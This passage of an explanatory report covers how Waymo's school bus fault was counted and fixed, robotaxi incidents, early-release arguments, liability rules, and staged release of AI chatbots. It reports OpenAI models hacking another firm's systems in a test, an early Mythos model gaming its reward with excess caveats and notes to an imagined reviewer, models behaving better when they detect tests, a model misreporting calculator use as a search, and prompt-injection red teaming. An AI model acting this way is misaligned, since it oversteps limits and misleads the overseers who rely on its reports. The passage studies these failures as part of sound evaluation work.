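| Stopped, then drove on | The software treated the car as blocking a priority vehicle | Yes |
| Never stopped, or passed one stop arm and halted before the other | None | Only if the car recognises the signals in time |
| Drove around the front of a bus in Atlanta | Waymo says the lights and stop sign were not visible from where the car was | Probably not |
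| Stopped, requested help, then drove on | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | No |

Waymo's own numbers are consistent with this. It linked 12 citations to the fault in the recall, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin had recorded 19 violations by then, and Atlanta's schools had counted six since May, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports. Of the other 13, some may have happened before the August release spread, some may have had other causes, and Waymo may not have known about others. The November release also included other improvements for stopped school buses, which suggests that Waymo's engineers knew of more than one weakness.

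How a company labels these events determines what it counts as fixed. If engineers group them by what the car did, a correct repair of one fault looks like a failure when another fault causes the same violation. Grouping them by cause avoids this, but engineers may then declare a fault repaired while cars keep passing stopped school buses. Engineers need to know the causes to make repairs, but parents and regulators can reasonably judge the company by the total number of violations.

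### How often it happened

The 12 citations fell within about 7.3 weeks. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so:

12 citations / (7.3 × 2 million miles) ≈ 0.8 citations per million miles

That is one citation every 1.2 million miles, though with so few citations the 95% interval runs from roughly one every 0.7 million miles to one every 2.4 million. This rate helps explain why the gradual release in August and September didn't expose the fault. While a tenth of the fleet was running the new version, Waymo could expect about one citation every six weeks.

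The true rate of illegal passes was certainly higher, since a citation requires a camera or a police officer and Waymo counted only citations linked to one fault. Miles are also the wrong denominator, because most of them include no school bus. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer referred to "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the fleet had 2,000 encounters a week during the autumn, it received about one citation for every 1,200 encounters. At 5,000 a week, it received one for every 3,000. NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but no such figure is public.

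Without it, outsiders can't check Waymo's claim that the November update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", as reported in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo's good overall injury record isn't enough to confirm the claim, because a car can be safer than human drivers in general and worse at one task.

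National figures give the claim some support. An association of school transport directors estimates from surveys that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so that is 14 illegal passes per million miles, or 17 times Waymo's citation rate while its cars had the fault. But the national estimate includes passes that led to no citation, while Waymo's rate counts only citations. If only one in 17 of Waymo's illegal passes led to a citation, which is quite possible, the two rates would be equal.

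The comparison is fairer in Austin, where the same cameras record all vehicles. By January the district had cited more than 7,000 vehicles, and Waymo's 24 violations made up about one in 290 of those citations. Waymo therefore did better than the average driver only if its cars made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

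The district's assistant police chief pointed out that about 98% of people cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, which has many cars in Austin, while most people drive one and may seldom meet a stopped bus. But a shared policy is supposed to let every car learn from one car's mistake, and by that standard 24 violations are a poor result.

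### What the federal query can settle

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, nearly three quarters of the vehicles the company owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

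A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Even if a majority of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile could have risen or fallen, depending on the period they cover. The cars drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, before the fix, and more than 100 million between then and the end of June 2026. If NHTSA's incidents cover that whole period and are split about evenly, the rate per mile has fallen by roughly 80%. If most of them come from Waymo's answer to NHTSA's information request, which covered incidents only up to 3 December 2025, a majority after the fix would mean that the rate had risen, because those incidents would have happened in 16 days, against about nine weeks for the ones before it.

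Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". If that account is complete, it is better evidence than anything the company had in December. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. At the autumn 2025 rate, the district alone would have recorded about 30 violations in those weeks, so chance could not explain a total of zero.

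However, a citation is a narrower thing than an incident. In Atlanta, police reviewed the school bus violations of 2025 and mailed Waymo a "notice of violation" for each, and Waymo hasn't said whether its claim includes such notices. An officer there who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had to write a report instead of a citation, because the courts couldn't process one. Districts without bus cameras may record nothing at all. Waymo also says that none of the incidents involved a collision, and no public record contradicts it. (The Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 is a separate case and apparently did not involve a bus.)

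### Restricting the cars until a fix works

On 20 November, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo rejected the district's demand and disagreed with its assessment of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient.

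Waymo had some good reasons not to pause. Pausing would have stopped its service for more than eight hours a day, including rush hours, and some passengers would have ridden with human drivers instead. The fix was already in every car, and no driver, human or automated, can guarantee never to break a traffic law.

Waymo's case was weaker in October, when its engineers knew the cause of the fault and the cars were still driving with it, and again from mid-December, when violations had continued after the fix. The violations in those periods are the "further events" in the formula for the cost of a lesson. Waymo could have avoided many of them with a much smaller restriction than the district demanded, such as routing its cars away from streets with scheduled bus stops when buses were due.

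Five months later Waymo did restrict its cars, because of a different fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. That same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed the cars' maps and added weather controls to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records that the permanent remedy was still under development in May.

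| | School buses | Flooded roads |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the fault | An update in August 2025 | Present in software since 2022 |
| From first known event to first protective change | 44 days | Same day |
| From first known event to protection in every car | 56 days | Same day |
| Type of protection | New software | Narrower operating domain |

Part of the difference is that Waymo had no software fix for floods, so a restriction was the only quick protection, but in October it expected to have a fix for school buses within weeks. Losing control in deep water can also wreck the car and hurt its passengers, and a robotaxi company loses little business by avoiding a few fast roads in heavy rain. Avoiding school buses would have lost Waymo more business, because they run every school day at the busiest times. But school buses are much easier to predict than floods, since the district knows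 where and when each one will stop.

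## Who pays for the lessons

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo kept running its cars near school buses while its engineers worked on a repair. The company avoided losing fares, but children at bus stops were exposed to the risk. Learning on public roads often divides risks and benefits this way. The company keeps the data and sells a better service, and future road users get safer cars, while the people near today's cars bear the risk.

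Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, describe learning from fleet deployment as a mismatch between public risk and private benefit. The safety engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that such learning can shift risk from future road users to present ones.

### Three incidents

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was passing a line of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last car and ran into the road from behind an SUV, and the Waymo hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had been doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end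 of a 15 mph zone.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. In its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the impact energy.

That comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car should have been more cautious to begin with, since it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles close by. A small difference in speed could have mattered. Over a given distance, equally hard braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed:

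17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225

A car braking just as hard from 15 mph over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo may be right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but the car may still have been going too fast for the location.

In the second incident, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report about driverless car* (2024), the Cruise ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. Pulling over is a common fallback after a crash, but here it caused further harm.

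Other companies needed to know about the dragging, because their cars might do the same. But Cruise left it out of its report to NHTSA, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. California revoked the company's permit, and NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million. Prosecutors announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise would also pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the criminal fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but put off pursuing it as long as the company keeps to the terms.

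The third incident, which involved no collision, followed a shooting in downtown Austin on 1 March 2026 in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others. A Waymo blocked the street as an ambulance approached, and the ambulance had to take another route. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it, and that officials saw no significant effect on patient care.

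On another night, a short delay might kill a patient. That death would not appear in comparisons of Waymo with human drivers, because the car would not have hit anyone. Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic, near misses and cars that ignored police directions. The city recorded only two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, although federal figures are higher.

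### The argument for releasing cars early

Waiting also leads to deaths. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and those victims didn't consent to a delay either. In 2017, the RAND researchers Kalra and Groves tried to calculate how many people would die if regulators waited for nearly perfect cars. Kalra had also co-written RAND's earlier mileage estimate.

Kalra and Groves's report *The Enemy of Good* compares letting people buy automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains the model behind the comparison. The user chooses how quickly the cars spread and improve, how much people travel, and how safe other cars become. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars.

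Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports on a study of 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting to release the vehicles at best saved about as many lives as releasing them early, and at worst led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also did better in the short term under nearly all conditions.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives one pair of scenarios in detail:

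| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Almost perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simple formula shows where the difference comes from:

lives saved in a year = deaths without automated cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

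If there were 40,000 road deaths a year without automated cars, automated cars that drove 2% of miles and were 15% safer would save 120 lives a year. If they drove 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save 28,800. Nearly all the benefit therefore arrives decades after release, and little of it comes from the cars' initial 10% safety advantage.

Applying this formula to every year up to 2070, with steady growth in the cars' share of miles, gives a rough copy of RAND's comparison and lets us change its assumptions:

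| Release | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2040, 90% safer | 432,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer, never improving | 96,000 |
| 2025, 90% safer, spreading in 30 years | 864,000 |
| 2020, 10% more dangerous, improving to 90% safer by 2035 | 834,000 |

The first two totals are lower than RAND's because they leave out growth in travel, but the ratio between them is almost the same. In the third, the cars don't improve, and early release does much worse than waiting. In the fourth, developers reach 90% within five years by other means, such as simulation and supervised driving, and waiting has no disadvantage. The case for early release therefore depends on whether experience with the public speeds up improvement by many years.

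In the last row, cars that start out more dangerous than human drivers cause about 30 extra deaths in their first year and a half, which hardly affects the total. Kalra and Groves did not propose releasing such cars, but if only the total number of lives matters, there is little reason to forbid it. Koopman and Widen object that following this reasoning puts people at greater risk now for benefits that may never come.

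The model does not predict how fast the cars will improve. Rapid improvement is more believable than it was in 2017, because Waymo's cars are now far beyond the 10% threshold for injury crashes. But Waymo's injury record doesn't show how much of the improvement required exposing the public to less safe versions. A new release can also be worse than the last, as happened with the update that made the cars pass school buses.

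Kalra did not treat the numbers as settling the matter. She warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, an automated vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

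### Whose risk goes down

Suppose automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit in school crosswalks by cars that ran a red light. Koopman uses this deliberately extreme example in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* to show that most people care about more than the total number of deaths. He calls such a concentration of deaths a risk hot spot.

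Koopman and Widen would therefore require a car to meet several conditions. It should cause no more harm on average than comparable human drivers, put no extra risk on vulnerable groups, almost never drive negligently, and have no specific defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Doing very well on one condition could not make up for failing another.

Waymo's record so far partly answers this objection. Its cars have injured far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than its benchmark predicts, so they have not protected passengers at the expense of everyone else. The record can't rule out extra risk for smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off a bus. Such concentrated risks are more likely with shared software than with human drivers, because every car has the same weakness.

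A commenter on one of Koopman's articles asked whether many fewer deaths overall would justify worse driving in a few rare situations. The fewer deaths might well justify it if a company could not prevent them without accepting the worse driving. However, a company can often keep its cars out of those situations while it works on a fix. This loses the company revenue but still saves lives elsewhere.

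Comparing a car with the average can also make its software look safer than it is, because the car may be safer for other reasons. Suppose a new car with automatic emergency braking is much safer than the average car on the road. Its self-driving feature could make it somewhat more dangerous and still leave it safer than average. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, after adjustment. A fair test must compare the same kind of car with and without the software.

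### Consent and the rules for medical research

Unlike passengers who choose to ride in a robotaxi, the girl in Santa Monica did not choose to encounter one. Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* calls autonomous cars on the freeway a social experiment to which few people have consented.

Learner drivers don't ask pedestrians for consent either, but society accepts the risk because it licenses drivers and holds them responsible for the harm they do. Koopman points out that young drivers are also few and become safer within years, whereas a city of cars that drove like 18-year-olds could be more dangerous for a long time. Nobody can ask every pedestrian for permission, so the practical question is who may accept the risk on their behalf.

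Medical research has an answer for patients who can't consent. Goedicke and colleagues start from the Common Rule, the main US regulation for federally funded research on people. They argue that testing cars on public roads fits its definition of research, a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. The rule doesn't bind most car companies, because the government doesn't fund their tests, but its principles may still apply:

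- Respect for persons normally requires informed consent.
- Beneficence requires researchers to keep harm low and to expect benefits that outweigh it.
- Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits.

A patient who arrives unconscious can't agree to try a new treatment. US rules let a review board approve such a study anyway, if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish enough about the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues suggest that approval by public authorities could play the same role for cars, if companies give the authorities the data they need to judge the risk.

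In Austin, the authorities closest to the people at risk had no power to decide whether to accept that risk. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, and when the school district asked Waymo to pause service during school bus hours, the company refused. The state's elected lawmakers did approve automated vehicles in general, but that is a weaker form of consent than approval based on a review of a specific project and its risks.

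The comparison with medicine holds best while nobody knows how safe a version is. Once a fleet has a strong safety record, a pedestrian is probably safer around one of its cars than around the human driver it replaces, which isn't true of a person exposed to an untested drug. Another difference is that an unconscious patient may benefit directly from the treatment, while a pedestrian benefits only if the robotaxi replaces a more dangerous car.

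Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an author who thinks a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless testing would have been stopped. The number of deaths alone isn't enough to tell, because a trial's monitors compare patients who received the drug with patients who did not. Fewer deaths among those who received it would be a reason to continue. But trial plans often state in advance what result would end the trial, and independent monitors often review the data along the way. Robotaxi fleets generally lack both safeguards. A drug also stays the same during its trial, while a fleet's software changes every few weeks or months.

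### What the law can do for the people at risk

Several legal and regulatory tools can move some of the cost back to the company. They do different jobs.

| Tool | Prevents harm | Compensates victims | Reveals what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claims | Indirectly, if companies fear having to pay | Yes, if the driving was careless | Sometimes, in court |
| Product liability | Indirectly | Yes, if the product was defective | Sometimes, through company records |
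| Insurance | A little, through its price | Yes, often without a trial | Mostly to the insurer |
| Permits | Yes, if an authority can refuse or suspend them | No | Some information |
| Crash reports | Only if someone acts on them | No | Yes |
| Sharing lessons | Yes, near other companies' cars | No | Yes, at least to other companies |

In a negligence claim, a court asks whether a driver took reasonable care. Koopman and Widen want courts to apply the same test to driving software and to hold the manufacturer responsible if the software fails it. In Santa Monica, a court would ask whether a careful driver would have passed that line of cars at 17 mph, which is easier to argue about than the design of a neural network. A good average safety record would not be a defence, since a person with 40 years of perfect driving is still liable for running a red light. US law is unsettled on whether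 this approach applies to software.

A product liability claim depends instead on whether the product was defective. Where liability is strict, the victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but still has to show that a defect caused the injury. That can require expert witnesses and the company's data, so a claim for minor injuries may not be worth bringing.

### The Benavides verdict

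The largest recent test of these rules involved a supervised car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) adds that it ran a stop sign and rammed a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly hurt.

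In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the verdict required Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

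Tesla's supporters want an appeals court to overturn the $243 million Autopilot crash verdict against the company. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

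The verdict matters because companies can otherwise let the driver take the blame for a system's failures, a role researchers call a moral crumple zone. After the Tempe crash, for example, the test driver received probation and Uber faced no criminal charge. But liability can be slow. In the Benavides case, more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the family may still be waiting for the money.

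### New European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it lets both buyers and injured bystanders claim compensation. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

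Several provisions suit systems that keep changing. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by its own later update, such as the one Waymo's August 2025 update introduced. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. If a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

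The directive leaves a gap for the rarest faults. In countries that allow the defence, a company can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The first victim of an undiscoverable fault might then receive nothing, even though the company learns from the crash.

### Insurance and permits

Insurance can pay victims without a long trial, and it spreads the cost over every ride. It prevents less harm than one might expect. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and a hypothetical average claim of $100,000, claims would cost 6.7 cents a mile. A release that doubled the crash rate would add only another 6.7 cents, and the insurer wouldn't know until the claims arrived. Insurers also wouldn't pay a patient who can't prove that a blocked ambulance made their condition worse.

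A permit can prevent harm because an authority can refuse it before the cars arrive or withdraw it afterwards. When California revoked Cruise's permit, it protected people from the company's next mistakes, which the later fines could not do. How much a permit protects people before the first crash depends on the evidence the company must provide. The Texas Tribune reported that from the end of May 2026, Texas would require operators to have state authorisation to carry passengers. Operators must certify in writing that their cars can obey traffic law and provide a plan for emergency responders. The plan could help ambulance crews, but the certificate relies on the company's own judgement of its cars.

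The US federal government does not approve cars before their release. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Tesla began giving rides in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal, in September 2026. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that a day later NHTSA began investigating whether the car complied with federal rules. In Europe, independent parties test a vehicle before an authority approves it.

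In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman proposes a system like the points on a human driver's licence. Repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating, or to keep its cars out of the situations where the violations occur, even if no one had been injured. Fines alone had little visible effect in Austin, where Waymo paid each of the school district's tickets on time while violations continued. A points system would work faster than liability and cover near misses, but regulators would have to adjust it for fleet size, because a thousand cars will collect more violations than one driver even if each car drives better.

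### Reports and shared lessons

Companies must file crash reports with NHTSA, and one of these led the agency to open the Santa Monica investigation five days after the crash. Such a report can shorten the time others are exposed to the same fault, though it can't help the person already hurt.

The public sees only part of each crash report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about an SUV that crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo head-on in Los Angeles. Waymo had to file the report because someone went to hospital. The published text omits the exact date and the street names, so a city can't use it to find a dangerous junction. Crash reports also don't cover harm that occurs without a crash, such as a delayed ambulance. Cruise's false report shows that regulators need another way to check what companies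 tell them.

Sharing lessons between companies could save the most people from repeated faults. In the earlier example, a company that notices a quarter of harmful events discovers a fault after it has caused four of them on average. If five companies' cars have the same fault and each company learns only from its own fleet, about 20 harmful events happen before all five know, compared with an average of four if the first company to notice tells the others.

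US airlines already pool safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which Goedicke and colleagues discuss as a model. They want car companies to give a trusted body detailed data on crashes, near-crashes and disengagements during tests. They see this partly as a way to give something back to the communities that bore the risk, although it would not pay the medical bills of anyone who was hurt.

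Companies have reasons to resist sharing what they learn. Driving data gives them an advantage over competitors, and one company's repair may not fit another's software. But they could share a description of the danger without the repair. For example, without seeing Cruise's code, any company can test how its cars behave when a person is trapped underneath.

Much of this sharing depends on recommendations from the NTSB, which companies don't have to follow. Koopman expects the agency's final report on the school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months. By then, each company may have released many new versions of its software.

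## How general AI systems are released in stages and corrected

Chatbot companies call their version of the learning loop iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages and using what they learn from each stage to correct the next. A robotaxi company can begin with a few streets, but a general AI system answers whatever its users ask, so its maker mostly limits who may use it and which tools it has.

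### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text, so at first it published only a small version. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Releasing the model in stages gave researchers time to look for misuse. But anyone could download and keep a published version, so OpenAI couldn't undo a release that went wrong. ChatGPT runs on the company's own servers, so OpenAI can change or withdraw a model for everyone.

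By 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the view that AI advances in sudden leaps. On that view, developers can learn little about future systems from current ones and should treat even a weak system as if it were dangerous. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now takes the view that AI advances gradually, so the failures of each system help developers make the next one safe. It says the company learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles".

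Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and disputed this history. He argued that GPT-2 had deserved caution and that releasing it in stages was itself iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports his larger worry that the new statement makes OpenAI more inclined to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage and OpenAI both accept release in stages but differ over how much evidence of danger should be enough to delay the next stage.

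OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access because the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience had strengthened the case for iterative deployment.

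OpenAI published that conclusion on 20 July. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. By late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and its position included slowing capability growth when safeguards can't keep up (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

### Who gets access first

Anthropic has relied more openly on restricting access. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them. The public can now use Claude Fable 5, which has programs that block prohibited hacking requests, while selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without those blocks.

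Google's security work centres on automated attacks against its own models. In written testimony to Congress, Hansen (2025) described an internal team that constantly attacks Gemini, Google's family of models, in realistic ways. Some attacks hide instructions in material that Gemini reads, to trick it into revealing sensitive information. Google then trains Gemini on the attacks. The attacks reveal weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, but fewer of the problems that can arise with ordinary users.

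The US government also helps decide when models are released, though its role is unsettled. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate the most powerful models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already could with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its latest models widely only after weeks of talks with officials about misuse.

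### The working parts

A typical update passes through these stages, though companies sometimes skip or reorder them.

1. Tests before release. Automated tests measure skills such as coding and check for dangerous answers. Staff talk to the model, and for the most capable models inside and outside experts try to make it misbehave, which is known as red teaming.
2. Selected access. Employees, trusted organisations or volunteers use the model before the public does.
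3. Partial rollout. A small share of users gets the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. This comparison is an A/B test.
4. Monitoring. Programs search conversations and agents' actions for signs of trouble, sometimes blocking an action before it takes effect.
5. User reports. People press a thumbs-down button, complain to the company or post examples online.
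6. Rollback. The company returns users to the previous version.
7. Retraining. Engineers change the training data or the rewards, and add the failure to the tests for later versions.

Monitoring general AI systems requires triggers, just as monitoring a car fleet does. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, then check whether the chatbot did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely as randomly chosen ones to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. That improvement is modest. If one in 1,000 ordinary conversations contained a violation, only about one in 500 of the conversations found by the search would contain one. The search would also tend to miss misbehaviour that users enjoy.

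Developers can also roll back a model before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on an early Mythos model in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add too many caveats because a reward meant for honesty favoured them. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before these habits appeared and changed the training tasks that had caused them.

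### Replaying past conversations

The closest thing to shadow mode is to have an unreleased model reply to conversations that people have already had with an older one. Users never see the new replies, so the replies can't mislead or upset them. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation.

1. A program removes identifying details from recent conversations and picks user messages from them at random.
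2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest, including the old model's reply.
3. The candidate writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds.
5. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the same graders count misbehaviour in its real conversations, which shows how good the forecast was.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after that model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

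When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was correct in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error of the forecasts as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

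However, a much simpler forecast did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the changes a company most needs to know about before a release, and was closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

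The largest error was for calculator hacking, a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, apparently because the replayed browser did not behave enough like the real one. An audit of replayed conversations would still have found the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Replay can therefore reveal a fault even when its estimate of how often the fault occurs is badly wrong.

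As with shadow mode, the recordings come from the old system's behaviour, but this mattered less than experience with driving would suggest. Williams and colleagues estimated that with a perfect copy of the model's tools and surroundings, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. But each replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have answered or where the conversation would have gone after 20 more replies. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

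Agents are harder to replay because they act as well as write. Letting a candidate repeat an old task with live tools could delete real files, so OpenAI has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. It used 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. At first, a program could easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. After the simulating model received the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, the program's accuracy fell close to chance.

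Realistic tests are also harder for models to recognize. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but OpenAI has also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The average error was 2.4-fold with 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. An outside evaluator could use the public data to check roughly whether a company's new model is better or worse than its last.

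As on the road, tests can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including it, while 500 million real conversations would include it about 50 times. The study's sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had refused to share their data, so a failure confined to those uses could be common among them and still not appear in the sample.

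### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

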